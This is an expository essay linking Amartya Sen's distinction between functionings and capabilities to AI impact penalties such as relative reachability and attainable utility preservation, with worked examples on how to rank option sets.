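# Sen's capabilities and functionings as a basis for AI impact measures that protect other people's options

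## The side-effect problem and the proposal to penalise lost options

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes something outside its task. AI safety researchers developed such penalties in the late 2010s to guard against side effects, which are changes that an agent causes but its task does not require. Some penalties measure how much the state of the world has changed, while others measure what remains attainable. The second kind comes close to a distinction that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew, for different purposes, between what a person achieves and what a person is able to achieve. A designer who wants an AI system to leave people's options intact needs to know whether the existing penalties actually ensure this.

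### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker. The robot would be working correctly, but its objective leaves out the vase, so breaking it doesn't reduce the reward, and saving even a little time is enough to favour the straight path.

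Most work on impact penalties describes such an agent with a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is a number that the designer assigns to taking a in s. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

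Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value function V(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the best policy from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) fixes the first step: take a now, and act optimally afterwards. In symbols, with E for the expected value and s₀ = s:

V(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

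Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) is then the largest of the Q-values available in s. The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

An example with invented numbers shows why the robot breaks the vase. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot receives a reward of 1 on the step that delivers the box, and the straight path takes four steps while the detour takes six. If the routes split at the first step, going straight has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729, and taking the detour has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. Neither value takes the vase into account, so the best policy goes straight through it, for a gain of about 0.139 over the detour.

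### Why not a list of forbidden effects

A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it could also cause other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that a designer may be unable to identify every such disruption in advance. In practice, designers patch the reward by hand, one misbehaviour at a time. This is tedious and, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, does nothing about effects that nobody foresaw or observed. They expect the problem to grow, since more able systems will be better at finding the gaps in an incomplete specification. Several of these authors compare this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 for classical AI and which concerns how to specify all the things that an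 action does not change.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the side-effect problem by splitting the designer's intended reward into two parts. One part covers the task, and the other covers how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task is. Designers find the first part relatively easy to specify because the task is what they built the agent for. They are more likely to make mistakes in the second because it has to cover everything else that could happen. An impact penalty roughly approximates this second part.

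Amodei and colleagues give two reasons why a rough stand-in might work. Side effects resemble each other across tasks (knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting), so a solution for one task may carry over to others. And the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. The second reason depends on where the agent is operating. It is plausible for a tidy office but much less so for a situation that the people in it want changed. A penalty on all change also penalises changes that everyone would welcome, and both Amodei and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that designers want to avoid harm, not change as such.

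### The general form of the penalty

Nearly all the proposals share one structure:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent brought about, and b is the baseline, the situation the penalty compares it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and the weight λ sets how heavily to penalise that deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the same idea as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty and μ is the weight.

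The penalty discourages impact without forbidding it. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain why with a second example, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible change would stop the agent from breaking the eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. A penalty can allow the agent to break the eggs and still deter it from breaking the vase. In the invented example above, suppose that breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 1, once, on the second step. Going straight is then worth 0.729 − 0.9λ, which is less than the detour's 0.590 when λ exceeds about 0.154. Suppose also that making an omelette takes four steps, brings a reward of 1 at the end, and requires breaking eggs on the second step, with the same penalty. Making it is better than doing nothing as long as λ is below 0.81. With any weight between these two values, the agent avoids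 breaking the vase and still makes the omelette, as the designer wants.

Such a range may not exist outside a made-up case. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They worry that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe zone in between, or that no useful action counts as low-impact at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, report better results in gridworlds, which are toy environments laid out on a small grid. There, a designer could apparently lower the weight until the agent became effective, with less risk of deploying one that was not cautious enough. That is encouraging, but a gridworld with a single possible side effect is an easy test of Armstrong and Levinstein's worry. Researchers are still studying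 how to set the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Distance travelled, or options lost

The general form leaves open what d should measure. The most direct answer is the distance between two states of the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein developed a detailed version of this. They compare the world in which the AI receives its start signal (event X) with the world in which the signal fails and the AI stays off (¬X). The two worlds always differ at the level of particles, so they describe each world w by a list c(w) of millions or even billions of coarse variables, chosen to be as diverse as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty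 is the largest change in probability that switching on the AI makes to any such list, R = max over w of | P(c(w) | X) − P(c(w) | ¬X) |. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The designer doesn't have to define harm, because the variables need no moral meaning, but for the same reason the penalty is the same for harmful and harmless disturbances of equal size. Armstrong and Levinstein raise other problems, including that an AI might find a loophole and that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact.

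Measuring a side effect by how far an object moves leaves out what can happen to the object afterwards. A robot can push a box one square along a wall, or one square into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The distance is the same, but after the first push the box can still go almost anywhere, while after the second it is stuck. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper that once the vase is in pieces, the agent can no longer succeed at any future task that involves it, such as putting flowers in it.

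*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compared the two kinds of measure in SafeLife, a suite of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live and die by fixed rules. One agent received a penalty for cells that differed from their initial values. Another received a penalty for changes in its ability to pursue an auxiliary reward function, which it was not asked to pursue and which served only to measure what remained attainable. The side-effect score measured how much an agent had disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

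The first agent kept side effects low in the three tasks with static surroundings, and in two of them lower than the second agent did, though it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, the first agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically, while the second earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. The static results probably overstate how well the distance penalty works, since the score is itself a distance between two arrangements of cells. Even so, counting changes can work quite well in a world where nothing else moves.

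Two penalties of the second kind dominate the literature. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises the agent for states that have become harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, penalises it for changes in the value it could obtain on a set of auxiliary reward functions.

Amartya Sen's account of welfare contains the philosophical version of this second kind of measure. He distinguishes a person's functionings from their capability set. Functionings are what a person is or does, such as being nourished or travelling to work. The capability set is all the combinations of functionings the person could achieve, of which they realise one.

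### Who has made the connection

The researchers who proposed these penalties did not derive them from Sen's work. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues started from reversibility. Earlier methods rewarded an agent for keeping its starting state reachable, so they penalised breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the single starting state with an average over all states. In 2019, Turner and colleagues started from the problem that designers write faulty reward functions. They model design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the factory's equipment, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue whatever objective turns out to be right. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued from the still unknown task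 that someone may want the agent to perform next. These three papers, Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, and the SafeLife study list no work by Sen in their references.

Explicit use of Sen came later, in work on the ethics of AI systems rather than on reward functions. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on Sen's notation to model what a person can do and be, and when an AI system may interfere with that. They don't cite Amodei, Armstrong or Krakovna, and they say the model is not currently intended for automated implementation.

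Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine Sen's approach with the work on side-effect penalties. They propose an objective for AI systems based on a measure of human power, name Sen's capability approach as its inspiration, and describe one component as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost term, at least lists both Sen's *Development as Freedom* and the two main penalty papers in its bibliography. *Be Considerate* (2021) is weaker evidence of a connection because it shares only a word with Sen. It refers to preserving the "capabilities" of other agents, but in that passage the word means courses of action that those agents could still start, with no claim about their worth to anyone.

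Heitzig and Potham also object that the two main penalties measure the options lost through an agent's actions from the agent's own perspective, rather than as a loss of human capability. In the room with the vase, a penalty on the robot's lost options applies because the robot can no longer do anything with the broken vase, and the penalty would be just as large if nobody in the building had ever wanted to use it.

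## What a person achieves and what a person is able to achieve

Describing what a person in that building loses when the vase breaks requires an account of people's options. Sen developed one for a different purpose, which was to decide which facts about people's lives to compare when judging who is worse off. In *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford, he argued that neither utility nor goods are a sufficient basis for this comparison. He proposed also considering whether people are able to do certain basic things, such as move about, meet their nutritional needs and take part in the life of their community. He introduced a notation for the idea in his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), discussed it alongside people's wider aims in his Dewey Lectures, published the same year, and returned to it in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992).

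The shortest statement of the distinction comes from Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*: "A functioning is an achievement, whereas a capability is the ability to achieve." Mere permission doesn't count as ability here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Capability Approach*, explains that a person must have all the means needed to achieve the doing or being in question. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, gives the case of someone who goes hungry because wages are low or there is no work. Nobody has stopped this person from looking for a better job, but being well nourished is still not in the person's capability set. (Sen and others also write of "capabilities" in the plural, meaning the parts of the set that concern particular areas of life, such as health or literacy.)

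### From commodities to a capability set

The 1985 notation describes how one person turns goods into a way of living:

1. A commodity vector x lists the quantities of goods the person holds.
2. A function c converts the goods into their characteristics, c(x), which are the useful properties of those goods. A loaf has calories and a bicycle provides transport.
3. A utilisation function f describes one way in which the person can use these characteristics. The set F contains all the utilisation functions open to the person, who picks one.
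4. The result is a functioning vector b = f(c(x)), which records what the person then is and does.

The person may also have a choice of goods. If X is the set of commodity vectors the person can obtain, the capability set is every functioning vector that some choice of goods and some way of using them would produce:

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

Parts of this are much older than Sen. In *The Standard of Living*, he recounts how the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange estimated French living conditions in the eighteenth century. Lagrange converted all vegetable foods into units of wheat, all meat into beef and all drinks into wine, which is a rough version of c. He also allowed for needs that varied with people's occupation and where they lived, which is a first step towards f.

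Two people with the same goods can have different capability sets, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben own the same model of bicycle, which neither can sell. Each has ten euros a day, enough for either a return bus ticket to work or a full meal. So both have the same X, which consists of bicycle and ticket or bicycle and meal. A day's functionings are a pair (w, n), where w is 1 if the person gets to work and n is 1 if the person eats properly. Ana can ride, so she can buy the meal and cycle to work, which gives (1, 1). She can also do only one of these, or neither. Ben's legs are paralysed, so he can get to work only by spending his money on the bus.

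Q(Ana) = { (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) }

Q(Ben) = { (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) }

Ben can get to work or eat properly, but he can't do both on the same day. A list of the single functionings open to him would be the same as the list for someone who can do both. Sen therefore defines the capability set as the combinations of functionings a person can achieve.

Ana and Ben differ in F, and the conditions that determine F are called conversion factors. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) follow the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in sorting these into personal factors, such as metabolism or reading skills, social factors, such as gender roles, and environmental factors, such as climate. They contrast owning a bicycle in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, with owning one in a desert. Even if Ben were able-bodied, his set would still lack (1, 1) if his neighbours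 did not tolerate people like him on bicycles, or if the only road were deep sand. Someone can therefore shrink a person's capability set without touching anything the person owns. If the council closes the cycle path, Ana still has her bicycle and her ten euros, but she can no longer both work and eat.

### Fasting and starving

Suppose Ana cycles to work one day and fasts. Her functionings are (1, 0), exactly the same as Ben's on a day when he takes the bus. Sen's own example is starker. Two people are starving, one because she is very poor and the other because his religion leads him to fast. The argument runs as follows:

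1. The two are equally undernourished, so their functionings are the same as far as nourishment goes.
2. If achievements alone settled how well off people are, the two would be equally well off in this respect.
3. They are not equally well off, because he could eat and she could not.
4. So a measure of how well off people are has to take in what they could have achieved, as well as what they did achieve.

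Most people will accept the third premise, but a critic can accept it and explain it differently. The man who fasts achieves a religious observance, and he is probably spared the fear that comes with having no food. Perhaps the two do differ in their achievements, and the description left some of those achievements out.

Another of Sen's cases is harder to explain away because only the alternatives change. Someone can live in style A, B, C or D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable, and the person goes on living in style A. Sen cautiously concludes that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in the person's living standard. He accepts that concentrating on functionings is right "to a great extent" when assessing how people live, and he gives special importance to the life actually chosen, but he argues that the alternatives should have some weight too.

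Sen's own statistics are mostly about functionings. He compares living standards in China and India in the early 1980s by life expectancy (67 years in China against 55 in India) and literacy (more than two-thirds against about a third). These figures are evidence about capability because hardly anyone chooses to die early or remain illiterate, so people who do probably had no alternative. The inference would fail for functionings that many people turn down, such as going to church or standing for office.

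### Why not measure goods, or contentment?

Goods are much easier to count than capability sets, but they can be a misleading substitute. Sen imagines two poor people, the less poor of whom buys and eats more food but is more undernourished because of a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. It would be odd to say that this person has the higher standard of living. Social conditions also matter. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. The same capability can therefore cost more in a richer country, which is one reason a poverty line may have to rise with average income even if it always represents the same capabilities.

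Among theories based on goods, Sen mainly criticized that of the political philosopher John Rawls, who judges people's advantage by their "primary goods", such as rights, liberties, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen finds an element of "fetishism" in this, because it treats advantage as something in the goods themselves rather than a relation between goods and persons. Rawls had set severe disabilities aside because he thought hard cases can distract our moral perception. Sen answers that people's needs also differ in ordinary cases, with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

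Utility is a relation between goods and persons, so that criticism does not apply to it. Sen's objection to utility begins with a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. As an invented example, suppose they have 100 units of income to share, and the disabled person gets utility √a from income a while the wizard gets 2√b from income b. Total utility is largest when an extra unit of income would bring each the same gain, which happens at a = 20 and b = 80. Utilitarianism thus gives a fifth of the income to the person already disadvantaged by the disability. A rule that equalises their total utilities would instead give that person 80 units.

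Now suppose the disabled person is cheerful by nature, and that this adds about 7.07 to their utility whatever their income. An equal split then gives both people a utility of about 14.1, so the rule that equalises total utility no longer gives the disabled person anything extra. The utilitarian split still gives them 20, because a fixed bonus doesn't change how much utility an extra unit of income adds. They have no shortage of primary goods either, yet they still can't get about. If you think this gives them a claim to help, the claim must rest on something other than utility or goods, and Sen suggests that it rests on what the person is able to do. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of rivals is. Sen acknowledges this, and regards the failure of the rivals as his main thesis, which would stand even if his own proposal did not.

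Cheerfulness in this example is luck. Sen is more concerned with contentment that deprivation itself produces, known as adaptive preferences. People with little hope of improvement learn to want what they can get, because continuing to want more would be painful. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a passage from *Commodities and Capabilities* in which beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives "come to terms with their respective predicaments". In the 1985 notation, happiness is a further function of functionings, u = h(b). A person who becomes resigned has a different h, but the same b and the same Q. A measure based on u would record an improvement although nothing the person does or could do has changed.

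Sen counts happiness as one valuable functioning among others, but he denies that it can stand for all the rest. His argument invites a charge of paternalism, since it permits an outsider to overrule people who say they are satisfied. Sen replies that being satisfied with one's life is different from judging it to be good. Someone who has learnt to be happy without something can still say without contradiction, "I still value x, but I haven't got it". On his view, paternalism means overriding a person's own evaluation, and he has set aside only the person's feelings and desires. This answers only part of the charge, because considered judgements can also adapt to circumstances. Where they have, an outsider must either accept the adapted judgement or overrule it.

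### Are options only a means?

The most common objection to Sen is that options matter only because they lead to achievements. Sen finds this view built into standard economics. A consumer's budget set contains everything they could afford to buy. If all of it disappeared except the bundle they were going to buy anyway, they would be just as well off as before by the textbook measure. People on both the left and the right have held this view. By Sen's account, Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly for what they produce, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms in much the same way, while James Buchanan and Karl Marx both valued freedom for its own sake.

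Sen replies in part that a person can lose freedom even when their choice stays the same. The consumer with one remaining bundle is less free than before, and whether this matters to the consumer's well-being is a separate question. On that question, Sen argues, most explicitly in *Inequality Reexamined*, that choosing is itself a valuable part of living, so a life is richer when the person chose it than when it was the only one available.

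If nobody knows what Ana will want tomorrow, even someone who sees options purely as means has good reason to keep hers open. The two views lead to different conclusions when someone can predict her choices. An AI system that knew she would choose A would still have a reason to leave B, C and D in place on Sen's view, but not on the instrumental view.

His reply concedes something to the objector, however. If choosing is a valuable activity, it is one of the things a person does and therefore a functioning, so the objector can add it to the list of achievements.

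Sen considers this possibility himself, using what he calls refined functionings. A refined functioning includes the alternatives in the description of the achievement, so choosing A when B is available is a different functioning from choosing A when B is not. "Fasting" is a refined functioning, and "going without food" is the unrefined one. If all functionings were refined, two people with the same achievements would also have had the same relevant alternatives, and a measure of achievements might be enough.

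One could replace each functioning vector b with the pair (b, Q), which records both the achievement and the set it came from. Ana's fast becomes ((1, 0), Q(Ana)) and Ben's hungry working day becomes ((1, 0), Q(Ben)), so the two no longer coincide. But this version is too sensitive, because any change in Q, however trivial, changes every pair that contains it. If a shop stopped selling one of ten brands of washing powder, all its customers' functionings would count as changed, even if they lived exactly as before. Sen asks only for descriptions that reflect the "relevant aspects of freedom". Somebody has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and evaluating a capability set requires the same decision.

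Refinement therefore moves the distinction into the description of achievements without removing it. An observer still needs to know whether a man could have eaten to tell that he is fasting. Sen adds that one can always ask which refined functionings are open to a person. He thinks the formal question is perhaps not very important, provided that freedom counts somewhere. A practical measure that records what people do and the state they are in, but not their alternatives, will give the same result for a person who fasts and a person who starves.

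### Who writes the list

Sen declines to make a general list of the functionings that belong in the vector b. The candidates are endless, since any activity can be subdivided further, and he says that picking out the valuable ones is itself a value judgement. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who collaborated with him in the late 1980s, does give a general list. It contains ten "central capabilities", including bodily health, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She derives them from the requirements of human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold.

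Nussbaum is specific about which capabilities matter because a theory of what governments owe people must be able to exclude some options. Ratti and Graves observe that a person may be able to become a hitman, but that having this option contributes nothing to a flourishing life.

Sen thinks the people concerned should choose which capabilities count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that a list drawn up on philosophical grounds bypasses democracy and ignores values that people have yet to form. He proposes public reasoning and a democratic decision, and he doesn't expect complete agreement, which is often unnecessary. Suppose four groups give literacy a weight of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 relative to health. If w is literacy's weight, one unit of literacy and two of health score w + 2, while two units of literacy and one of health score 2w + 1. The first total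 is larger whenever w is below 1, so all four groups prefer the first combination despite their disagreement about the weight. Where the groups' weights produce different rankings, Sen accepts leaving the alternatives unranked. Ranking whole sets of options raises further problems, because a set can grow while the options in it get worse.

Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, cites Thomas Pogge for the charge that Sen's approach is under-theorised and Robert Sugden for the charge that it is illiberal, because it is not neutral about what a good life is. A programmer has a more immediate difficulty, because they can't represent Q without choosing the components of b, and so can't refuse to write a list. Sen's position still rules out treating the programmer's choice as final, or as a technical matter on which the people affected have no say.

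### Well-being and agency

People also care about things other than how their own lives go. In his Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen therefore views a person both in terms of well-being, as someone whose interests others should consider, and in terms of agency, as someone who judges what is worth doing and acts on it. He holds that neither view can be reduced to the other. For example, a person who dies for a cause may achieve a great deal as an agent but nothing in well-being.

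Each view has its own version of the difference between achievement and freedom, which makes four things to assess. Wells applies them to Mohandas Gandhi's fast of 1932 against untouchability and against a British plan for separate electorates for untouchables:

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Gandhi is poorly nourished | He could eat, and chooses not to |
| Agency | He reaches a short-lived understanding with his rival B. R. Ambedkar | He can put a moral cause ahead of his own well-being |

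Nussbaum would drop the division between well-being and agency. Wells reports that she finds it obscure and calls it a "vestige of utilitarianism". He replies that Sen meant the two as ways of looking at the same case, each requiring different information, and never as separate components of a person. On this reading, their overlap is not an objection to the division.

The division is useful here because it shows a limit of capability sets. A capability set contains combinations of a person's own beings and doings, so it describes their freedom to achieve well-being. It can leave out aims that lie outside the person's own life. If the British government had made its electoral plan impossible to repeal, Gandhi could still have eaten or fasted, travelled and spoken as before, but he would have lost any chance of achieving what he was fasting for.

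## How to compare two sets of options

Once a designer has decided which outcomes belong in a person's option set, they still need a rule for comparing the set before and after the agent acts, because a penalty for lost options requires a number for the loss. If the agent has only removed options, the person surely has no more freedom than before, but it is unclear how much less they have. If the agent has removed some options and added others, it is unclear even whether the person has more or less freedom.

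Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mostly by the axiomatic method. They state a few conditions that a ranking of option sets should meet, then prove which rankings meet them all. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, recommends the method because it exposes conditions that look harmless but have unwanted consequences. Below, A ≽ B means set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means A offers more, and A ~ B means they offer the same amount. |A| is the number of options in A.

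### Counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {y} whenever x and y are different. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their ranking as it was.

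If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms imply that A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|. For four different options a, b, c and d, the first axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}, and swapping one option at a time in the same way shows that any two sets of equal size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom {a, b} ≻ {b}, and adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {b, c}. Repeating this step shows that an extra option always adds freedom.

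Pattanaik and Xu called this a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result that requires us to give up at least one of the axioms. In a variant of their example that replaces cars with buses, the first axiom implies that a town with only a train offers its residents as much freedom as a town with only a blue bus. If both towns add a red bus, independence implies that they still offer equal freedom, even though one now has a train and a bus while the other has two buses of different colours. An agent that closed the railway and repainted half the buses would therefore leave the number of options unchanged.

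Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the new option is to those already in the set. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tests this by weakening the axioms one at a time. If adding an option is only required not to reduce freedom, the result is either counting or a trivial ranking on which all sets are equal. If independence is also weakened, so that adding the same option to two sets can turn a difference into a tie but cannot reverse their ranking, a few more rankings become possible. Each of them counts options up to some limit k and ignores the rest. With k = 3, a person who has three options is as free as one who has three hundred. None of these rankings distinguishes good options from bad ones, so Foster identifies the first axiom as the source of the result. Cote considers that axiom beyond serious doubt because he can't see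 how two people who both lack any choice could differ in freedom.

A designer who accepts counting must still choose a scale, because the theorem only ranks sets of options. The number of options gives that ranking, but so does its logarithm or its square. The choice matters because a penalty subtracts an amount. By simple counting, going from 100 options to 99 is the same loss as going from two to one. With base-2 logarithms, the first loss is about 0.014 and the second is 1, which is closer to how most people would judge them.

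Counting also depends on where one option ends and the next begins. Hillel Steiner proposed measuring freedom as F / (F + U), where F is the number of actions a person can perform and U is the number that others prevent. A driver who puts an arm out of the window to signal a turn has moved an arm, put it through a window and signalled, which might be one action or three. Ian Carter, whose version Cote discusses at length, treats these as a single bodily movement. He then gives more weight to movements whose foreseeable effects cover more space and time. Someone whose handclap can start an avalanche is therefore freer, in that respect, than someone whose handclap only makes a noise. Under this measure, which avoids judgements about worth, being able to start an avalanche probably adds more to a person's freedom than being able to sign a contract.

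### The best option

The textbook measure behind Sen's budget-set example values a set by its best member alone. With u(x) for the utility of option x to the person, a number that is higher the more they prefer it, the value of a set A is:

V(A) = max over x in A of u(x)

Suppose Ana, the cyclist from the earlier example, can get to work by bicycle, bus or train, with utilities of 6, 3 and 1. Her set is worth 6, and it is still worth 6 if the bus and the train disappear. Under a penalty based on this rule, an agent that had correctly predicted her choice could close the railway and cancel the buses without being penalized.

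Foster derives this rule from axioms too. He replaces indifference between no-choice situations with the requirement that single options rank as the person ranks them, so {a} ≽ {b} exactly when the person likes a at least as much as b. He also requires that if A offers at least as much as B and at least as much as D, it offers at least as much as B and D combined. Let a be the best option in A. Then {a} ranks at least as high as each other single option in A, so {a} ≽ A by the second requirement. Adding options never makes a set worse, so A ≽ {a} as well, and the whole set ranks equal to its best member. Counting options violates the second requirement because it ranks one option equal to each of two others but below the two combined.

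The rule assumes that the person is well informed and fully controls the choice. Foster considers what happens when these conditions fail. If chance picked from Ana's set, the set's value would be the average utility, about 3.3, and removing the train would raise it to 4.5. If an enemy picked, the set's value would be the utility of the worst option, and removing the train would raise it from 1 to 3. In both cases an agent could improve the score by taking options away. People have only partial control over many real choices, for instance when an employer or a landlord has the final say.

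A more common problem is that nobody knows the utilities for certain. Suppose that on the day, Ana turns out to want a quiet seat and a book, so the bicycle is worth 0 to her and the train 5. The agent that removed the train and the bus has lowered her utility by 5, but its penalty was zero.

### Preferences that nobody knows yet

This kind of uncertainty gives the unchosen options value. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a set now and one item from it later. This person may prefer the union of two sets to either set alone. That can't happen under the best-option rule, because the union is always exactly as good as the better of the two sets.

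Kreps's theorem concerns a complete and transitive ranking of sets drawn from a finite number of options. It requires two things of the ranking. A set must be at least as good as any of its subsets. And if adding an option to some set improves it, adding that option to any smaller set within it must be an improvement as well. A ranking that meets both conditions behaves as if the person had a list S of possible future tastes and valued each set by the best option for each taste, added up:

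V(A) = Σ over s in S of [ max over x in A of u(x, s) ]

Here u(x, s) is the utility of option x if the person turns out to have taste s. Suppose Ana will wake up wanting either exercise or time to read:

| | Wants exercise | Wants to read |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 6 | 0 |
| Bus | 3 | 3 |
| Train | 1 | 5 |

With all three options, the bicycle is best for exercise (6) and the train is best for reading (5), so V = 11. Without the train, the bus becomes the best for reading, and V = 6 + 3 = 9. Without the bicycle, the bus becomes the best for exercise, and V = 3 + 5 = 8. Without the bus, V is still 11, because she still has the best option for each activity. Each option on its own gives V = 6.

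How much the loss of an option reduces the value of a set depends on what else is left. Losing the bus reduces it by 0 while the train is running, but by 3 once the train has gone. Losing the train reduces it by 2 while there is a bus and by 5 when there isn't. Losing both reduces it by 5 in either order. If an agent cancels the bus and the railway company later closes the line for its own reasons, the agent receives no penalty, even though cancelling the bus made the closure more harmful. A penalty based on this rule is therefore too small for removing backups, unless the designer also allows for the chance that other options will fail.

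In the theorem, the tastes are whatever list reproduces the person's ranking, and more than one list can do so. A designer rarely has Ana's complete ranking of sets and would have to supply the tastes and their utilities directly, so the scale of those utilities matters. If someone doubled all the numbers in the reading column, losing the train would lower the set's value by 4 instead of 2, which is more than the 3 for losing the bicycle. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1995 version Foster presents, multiplies the best utility for each taste by the probability of that taste. If Ana wants exercise nine days in ten, then with the original numbers losing the bicycle lowers the value by 2.7 and losing the train by only 0.2. This suits commuting, but for a fire exit the designer has to assign a very large utility to the rare day when it is needed, or the penalty for losing it will be close to zero.

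Foster's own proposal doesn't use probabilities. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every taste on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. The bicycle and the train together give (6, 5), which beats (6, 3) for the bicycle and the bus. But the proposal doesn't rank (6, 3) against (1, 5) for the train alone, since each is better for one taste. With a single taste, the proposal reduces to the best-option rule. If the list contains every logically possible ordering of the options, one set outranks another only when it contains all of the other set's options.

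Requiring a complete ranking in that state of total ignorance leads back to counting options. The derivation treats every preference ordering as equally likely and defines an option's utility as the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With three options in total, a set of one then has an expected value of 2, a set of two 8/3, and the full set 3. Larger sets always rank higher, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, but losing a second option lowers the expected value twice as much as losing the first. On this derivation, counting depends on an assumption about what people want, which is that they are as likely to want the worst available option as the best. Foster takes this as a sign of how unrealistic the rule is.

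All these versions also assume that Ana learns her taste before she has to choose. If she must buy a monthly ticket in advance, she might judge each option by its worst case, which is 0 for the bicycle, 1 for the train and 3 for the bus. Losing the bus made no difference before, but now it lowers what she can guarantee herself from 3 to 1. Foster discusses a similar example of Sen's about a filmgoer whose moods vary, and concludes that the right ranking depends on the order of events. This matters for a penalty because people who must commit in advance may depend on a middling option that nobody ranks first.

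### Variety

The two buses suggest another way to improve on counting: measuring how different the options are from each other. This needs no information about anyone's preferences, but simple versions go wrong. One uses the greatest distance between any two options in the set. Van Hees applies this to political opinions on a scale from left to right. By this measure, a country that permits only the two most extreme opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between. Marlies Ahlert, whose own measure has the same consequence, accepts it because she thinks this freedom depends mainly on the extremes. The fact that censors rarely bother with moderate opinions gives her position some support, but few people would want to live in a country that permits only extreme ones.

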